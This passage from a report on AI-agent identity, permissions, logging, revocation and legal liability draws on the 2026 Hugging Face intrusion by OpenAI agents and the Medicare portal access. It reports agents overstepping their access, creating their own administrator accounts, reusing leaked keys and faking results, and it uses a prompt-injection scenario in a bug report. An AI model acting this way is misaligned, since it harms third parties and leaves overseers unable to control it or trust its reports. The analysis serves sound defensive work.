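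Before the experiment, Noyan decided that a version fit for real use should withhold a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks, and that at least 90% of the permissions it granted, averaged over the 15 kinds, should be necessary. No version met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model that Noyan tried in place of the trained one, withheld a needed permission in 11% of tasks but granted at least one unnecessary permission in 42%. The trained model on its own withheld a needed permission in 21% of tasks and granted an unnecessary one in 23%.

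Noyan blames much of the remaining error on the permissions themselves. A single permission to read databases caused a quarter of the excess grants, because it covers both harmless and sensitive tables. Alice's employer has less of this problem, since its permissions already distinguish between repositories. Because permissions are predicted from the instruction before the assistant opens the bug report, the report can't influence the prediction unless Alice pastes it into her instruction.

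If the 23% figure held at her company and Alice set ten tasks a day, two or three of them would stop because a permission was missing. She would have to approve the access or leave the work undone, but with so few requests she would probably still read each one.

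## Logging, switching off and answering for an agent's actions

An agent with well-chosen permissions can still do harm, for example by following a planted instruction to delete the tests in repository A. The employer then has to find out what happened, stop the agent without stopping everyone else's work, and decide who is responsible.

### The four answers compared

Suppose the same incident happens under each answer. A sub-agent in Alice's bug session reads the attacker's report and copies files from repository C, while Alice's documentation session and Bob's session carry on as usual. For the fourth answer, suppose the coding assistant has its own directory entry, like the maintenance agent's.

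| The agent is | A log entry shows | Revocation stops | It leaves running | Innocent work it also stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's account, through a borrowed login | Alice | Everything under her login | Bob's session, which may read the same report | Alice's own work and her documentation session |
| The running program | The assistant and Alice | The assistant throughout the company | The same program at the provider's other customers | Alice's documentation session and Bob's session |
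| The single session | The sub-agent, the session, the assistant and Alice | The bug session and its sub-agents | Any session that has read the report or the bug session's notes | The rest of the bug fix |
| An account holder | The agent's entry, and Alice when it acts for her | Every session under that entry | Other agents made from the same blueprint | Alice's documentation session, Bob's session and any nightly jobs |

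Narrow revocation lets unaffected work continue, but it can also leave sessions running that have picked up the planted sentence. At nine in the morning the security team probably doesn't know how far the sentence has spread. It might reasonably suspend the whole assistant for an hour, search the log for every session that opened the bug report, and let the others resume. For that, the log has to identify sessions even if the off switch stops the whole program. So a company can keep records by one unit, such as the session, and switch off by another, such as the program. Choosing what to log is easier, since an extra name in a log entry takes up little space.

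The second and fourth rows are nearly the same here, differing mostly in what the employer can do afterwards. A directory entry lists a sponsor the investigator can ask, whereas a program's identifier leads to whoever runs the program, which for Alice's company is an outside provider.

### How long switching off takes

Ending a session at the provider stops the assistant's requests almost at once, because the program that makes them is no longer running. Delays before services refuse the assistant's token matter when somebody else has a copy of it, or when the employer can't stop the program.

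Suppose the authorisation server revokes the bug session at 9:00, but the sub-agent got a half-hour access token at 8:58. If the code host checks only the signature and expiry time, it will accept the token until 9:28. Many services also cache decisions, remembering a recent "allow" for a few minutes to avoid looking up permissions on every request. If the code host caches for five minutes and doesn't recheck the expiry time when it uses a cached answer, the last request could succeed at almost 9:33. The longest possible delay is therefore the token's remaining life plus the cache's.

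An operator can shorten the token lifetime or the time that permissions stay cached, but both changes have drawbacks. Five-minute tokens have to be renewed six times as often as half-hour ones, and everyone's work stops sooner if the authorisation server fails. Without a cache, the code host has to look up permissions for each of the hundreds of requests that a session may send.

Shared signals avoid much of this trade-off. The authorisation server notifies the code host at 9:00 that the session has ended, and the code host drops its remembered answers and refuses the token. But the notice has to reach every service that holds a relevant token. The file store behind the code host has a separate token, which names the code host as the current actor and the session only in the nested history. The file store may keep accepting that token unless it also gets the notice, and even then it has to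 look for the session's name in the nested history.

Removing the agent's directory entry is the slowest and widest step. Disabling the entry stops new tokens from being issued but, without signals, leaves the old ones valid until they expire. Deleting it immediately can also hinder the investigation, because investigators could no longer trace the identifier in the log to a sponsor or a list of permissions. It seems better to disable the entry first and delete it after the investigation.

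None of these steps undoes what the agent has already done. It may have saved notes, created accounts, or left a script running. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how much what an agent leaves behind can matter.

### What counted as one agent in the Hugging Face incident

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reviewed the incident for METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation. They counted each run, with its own transcript of actions and reasoning, as one agent, so the 1,200 agents and 700 attackers mentioned earlier are runs. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of runs, and the 1,200 are those that used a message board that agents had improvised in an internal software store.

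This counts each session as a separate agent. Nearly all the runs used one of two models, an internal research model for about 95% of the agents and GPT-5.6 Sol for about 5%. Some runs shared both model and task, so they could be told apart only as separate runs.

Outside observers could describe the same events as the work of one attacker. Fortune (2026) referred to "the agent" in the singular when reporting the impressions of a Hugging Face employee who had helped write the company's account. That was four weeks before the METR count appeared, and it may have been only a manner of speaking. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 refers at different points to an agent, a workload and an instance of a model.

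The agents' names didn't reliably show who had done what. Each agent chose its own name, often based on its task, and anyone could post under any name. Wijk and colleagues at first mistook one agent's name for a phase of a project, and weren't sure that each name belonged to a single agent. On 13 July one agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action it hadn't intended.

Some agents then began signing their messages with cryptographic keys. At least 19 published a key, and together they sent 429 signed messages. As with decentralised identifiers, a signature proved that the sender held the key, but only the first claim tied the key to a particular run. At least one agent apparently acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

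### How the investigators traced actions

Because the names proved little, Wijk and colleagues worked from the transcripts. To find out how complete their records were, they picked 100 messages at random and had AI agents search about 1,300 transcripts for the action that posted each one. The search found the exact action for 93 messages and a likely author for six more. In an earlier attempt with only about 285 transcripts, they had found who wrote three of 15 messages related to the attack.

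A good record of each session can make nearly every action traceable, even when many sessions share credentials, but an incomplete set of records is much less useful. Tracing took the three reviewers six days at OpenAI and about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided. They warn that the AI agents that did most of the reading were often unreliable.

Three details bear on what a company should log.

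Some transcripts had gaps because container restarts erased part of an agent's recent history from both its transcript and its context. One agent later found messages that it had no memory of sending. The investigator can still attribute those messages to the run, but they are missing from its transcript.

At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, also contained results that agents had deliberately faked. The fakes that Wijk and colleagues found were all small, obvious tests, but the researchers couldn't rule out subtler ones. This gives Alice's employer a reason to compare the provider's transcript with the code host's own log. If they differ, the code host's log is better evidence, because the session can write to it only by making requests.

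Finally, the transcripts of more than a thousand agents had no times for individual actions. The reviewers had to estimate them from moments when an agent happened to see the current time, and OpenAI supplied exact times for 20 actions as a check. This gap shows why Kasselman and colleagues' seemingly obvious rule that each record must include the time is worth stating.

### What containment acted on

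OpenAI had already intervened on 5 July, after agents compromised the software store. It took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and stopped giving new workloads a credential that many workloads had shared by design. The tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had improvised a new message board. Revoking the credentials had not changed the models or the tasks, many of which had no legitimate solution.

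Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected. The companies made the connection on 20 July, without relying on any agent's name. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored with an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion. Hugging Face had also found an OpenAI hostname and the same outside storage account.

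OpenAI's containment measures didn't target individual agents either. Its responders stopped the evaluation's active runs and then blocked new ones. They disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. They also removed 22 administrator accounts and ended six groups of containers, all of which the models had created. By 23 July OpenAI had reported that all workloads of the internal model's family were shut down, and it had locked away the weights. On 29 July it shut down one more version, which it had missed.

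The 22 accounts show a weakness in the fourth answer, which relies on directory entries to show who is responsible. An entry that an agent has made for itself has no sponsor, and a company that revoked only the agents it knew about would leave these accounts in place. OpenAI also reports that on 19 July agents running a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used them to regain administrator access. The earlier agents didn't need to be still running for this to happen.

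Shutting down a whole evaluation and then a whole model family was sensible in this case, because nobody could have sorted 700 attackers from the rest in a few hours and the shutdown mainly disrupted research. A provider that did the same to the model behind Alice's assistant would stop every customer's work. OpenAI now plans tools that can halt evaluations by type of workload, type of agent or task, which would give its responders options between stopping one run and stopping everything.

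### When each party learned about the Medicare portal

In the second incident, on 19 June Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had given the agent a question about medical spending. The government says that no personal information is believed to have been affected.

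Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs who knew what from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November.

| Who | When they learned that OpenAI's system was responsible | Days after the access |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's security team | By 12 August | 54 |
| Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 11 September | 84 |
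| Australian Signals Directorate, the digital intelligence agency | 15 September | 88 |
| Advisers to the responsible minister | 17 September | 90 |
| The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator | 19 September | 92 |
| The public | 24 September | 97 |

OpenAI found the access only because it was reviewing billions of past runs after the Hugging Face attack. It took another 29 days to write to Services Australia. Its email arrived on 10 September in an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody read it until the following afternoon. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI took "way too long", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The government was responsible for the nine-day delay between the email's arrival and the call to his office.

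Nothing in the published timeline suggests that Services Australia had noticed the access before the email. OpenAI told the agency that its model hadn't needed an account or a password, so the portal had no principal to record. A workload certificate or directory entry wouldn't have changed that, since a service receives those only when the visitor presents them. Signed web requests might have helped if OpenAI had signed its agents' requests and the portal had checked for signatures. The other way to attribute access is through a record kept by whoever runs the agent, which worked in this case after nearly two months.

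The naming also varied. OpenAI's email attributed the access to "an OpenAI model", while SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) and most other coverage used "agent". The difference hardly mattered to the Australian government, because it needed the company's name. A technician checking whether the same run had visited other sites would have needed more detail. Albanese listed three other Australian sites that OpenAI's models may have visited, and his deputy later said the activity there looked normal.

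### Who answers in law

An AI agent has no legal personality, so it can't own money, pay a fine or appear in court. A log that traces an action only as far as the agent therefore doesn't identify a person or organisation that can answer for any damage.

The law of agency is an obvious place to look for who answers for an AI agent's actions, but it uses the word "principal" differently from access control. Alice and the assistant can both be principals in access control, whereas in law the principal is the person on whose behalf someone else, the agent, acts. Broadly, under the common law, a principal answers for what her agent does within the authority she gave. She may also answer for acts beyond that authority if her own conduct led an outsider to believe that the agent had it. Employers are separately liable for many of the wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work.

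A program doesn't fit these rules, because agency requires two persons who agree to the relationship, and the agent owes duties to the principal. The usual alternative is to treat software as an instrument of whoever uses it, much as the Ninth Circuit did when it called Perplexity's assistant a tool. The questions used in agency law are still useful: who gave the authority, how far it extended, and what outsiders could reasonably believe.

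For the files from repository C, they point in different directions depending on which person one looks at.

- **Alice, the user**, asked for a bug fix. She never asked for the copying, and she had no practical way to foresee it. Her position would be worse if she had seen the assistant open repository C and let it continue.
- **Her employer, the deployer**, approved 10 repositories for an assistant that reads strangers' text. If a customer's data was among the copied files, the customer would most likely turn to the employer first, since that is who it dealt with.
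- **The provider** chose the model, runs the program and decides how sessions start sub-agents. It could have requested a token for repository A alone. Its contract with the employer may limit what it has to pay.

The attacker is more to blame than any of the other three but may be impossible to find. How a court would divide the loss among those three depends on the country, the contracts and the facts, and courts have decided few such cases.

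This inquiry is easier under some of the four answers than others. Under a borrowed login, the log leads only to Alice, who perhaps had the least control over what happened. A program's identifier also leads to the provider. A directory entry adds the sponsor at the employer, provided the sponsor is real and still works there. The session's name doesn't identify another person, but it leads to the transcript, which would show that the instruction to copy the files came from the bug report and not from Alice.

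Investigators did not have to decide whether a user, a deployer or a provider was responsible in either of the 2026 incidents, because OpenAI had built the models, was running them itself and had set the tasks. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about ordinary commercial use, where those roles belong to different parties.

Even with one company in all three roles, the legal result was unclear. According to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, a Russian-language article that relays reporting by Australia's ABC, the Australian government set up a taskforce to look for gaps in the law and determine whether OpenAI had broken any existing laws. Government sources initially thought it probably hadn't. The government's priorities for new legislation include heavier penalties and making developers responsible for what autonomous agents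 do. It planned to introduce a bill by the end of 2026 and pass it early in 2027. Making developers responsible would settle in advance a question of responsibility that agency law leaves open, at least when the developer also runs the agent. When a customer runs it, as Alice's employer does, legislators would still have to decide how much of the responsibility the developer keeps.

### Whether agent identity matters for blame or for containment

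Many arguments for giving agents identities appeal to accountability. Saltzer and Schroeder call a principal "the unit of accountability", which suggests that whatever is named in the log should answer for the action. Critics can reply that an agent can't answer for anything, and that its name is useful mainly for stopping it.

The Medicare case supports the critics. Everyone involved knew from the first sentence of OpenAI's email which company was responsible, but the government still didn't know whether it had broken the law. Assistant minister Andrew Charlton later criticised OpenAI's report as late, incomplete and wrongly addressed, and an identifier for the agent wouldn't have changed that complaint.

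In the Hugging Face case, the facts most relevant to blame also concern people. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity. Staff traced it to an evaluation that was using the software store as a message board, and those on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Anyone judging whether the company was careless would want to know who saw the alert and why they let the run continue, much more than which of the 700 agents first found a working credential.

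But the Hugging Face responders didn't need agents' names for containment, because they stopped an evaluation and then a model family. The names and transcripts of individual runs mattered later, when Wijk and colleagues tried to explain how the attack had started and spread. The critics' view that names matter mainly for stopping agents is therefore too simple.

Explaining what happened also helps to assign blame, particularly to individuals. A record of the session would either clear Alice of copying repository C or show that she typed the instruction herself. Which person or program made the mistake matters less for the company as a whole, because it will usually have to answer to outsiders either way.

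Containment will probably depend more on agents' names in ordinary companies than it did at OpenAI, because Alice's employer has to protect Bob's work. The assistant's name is enough to stop it quickly, but to restore Bob's session safely within the hour, the employer has to know which sessions read the bug report. If the dispute later reaches court, the employer will also need records that an agent's identifier doesn't contain, such as who approved access to 10 repositories, who received the first warning, and what they did about it.
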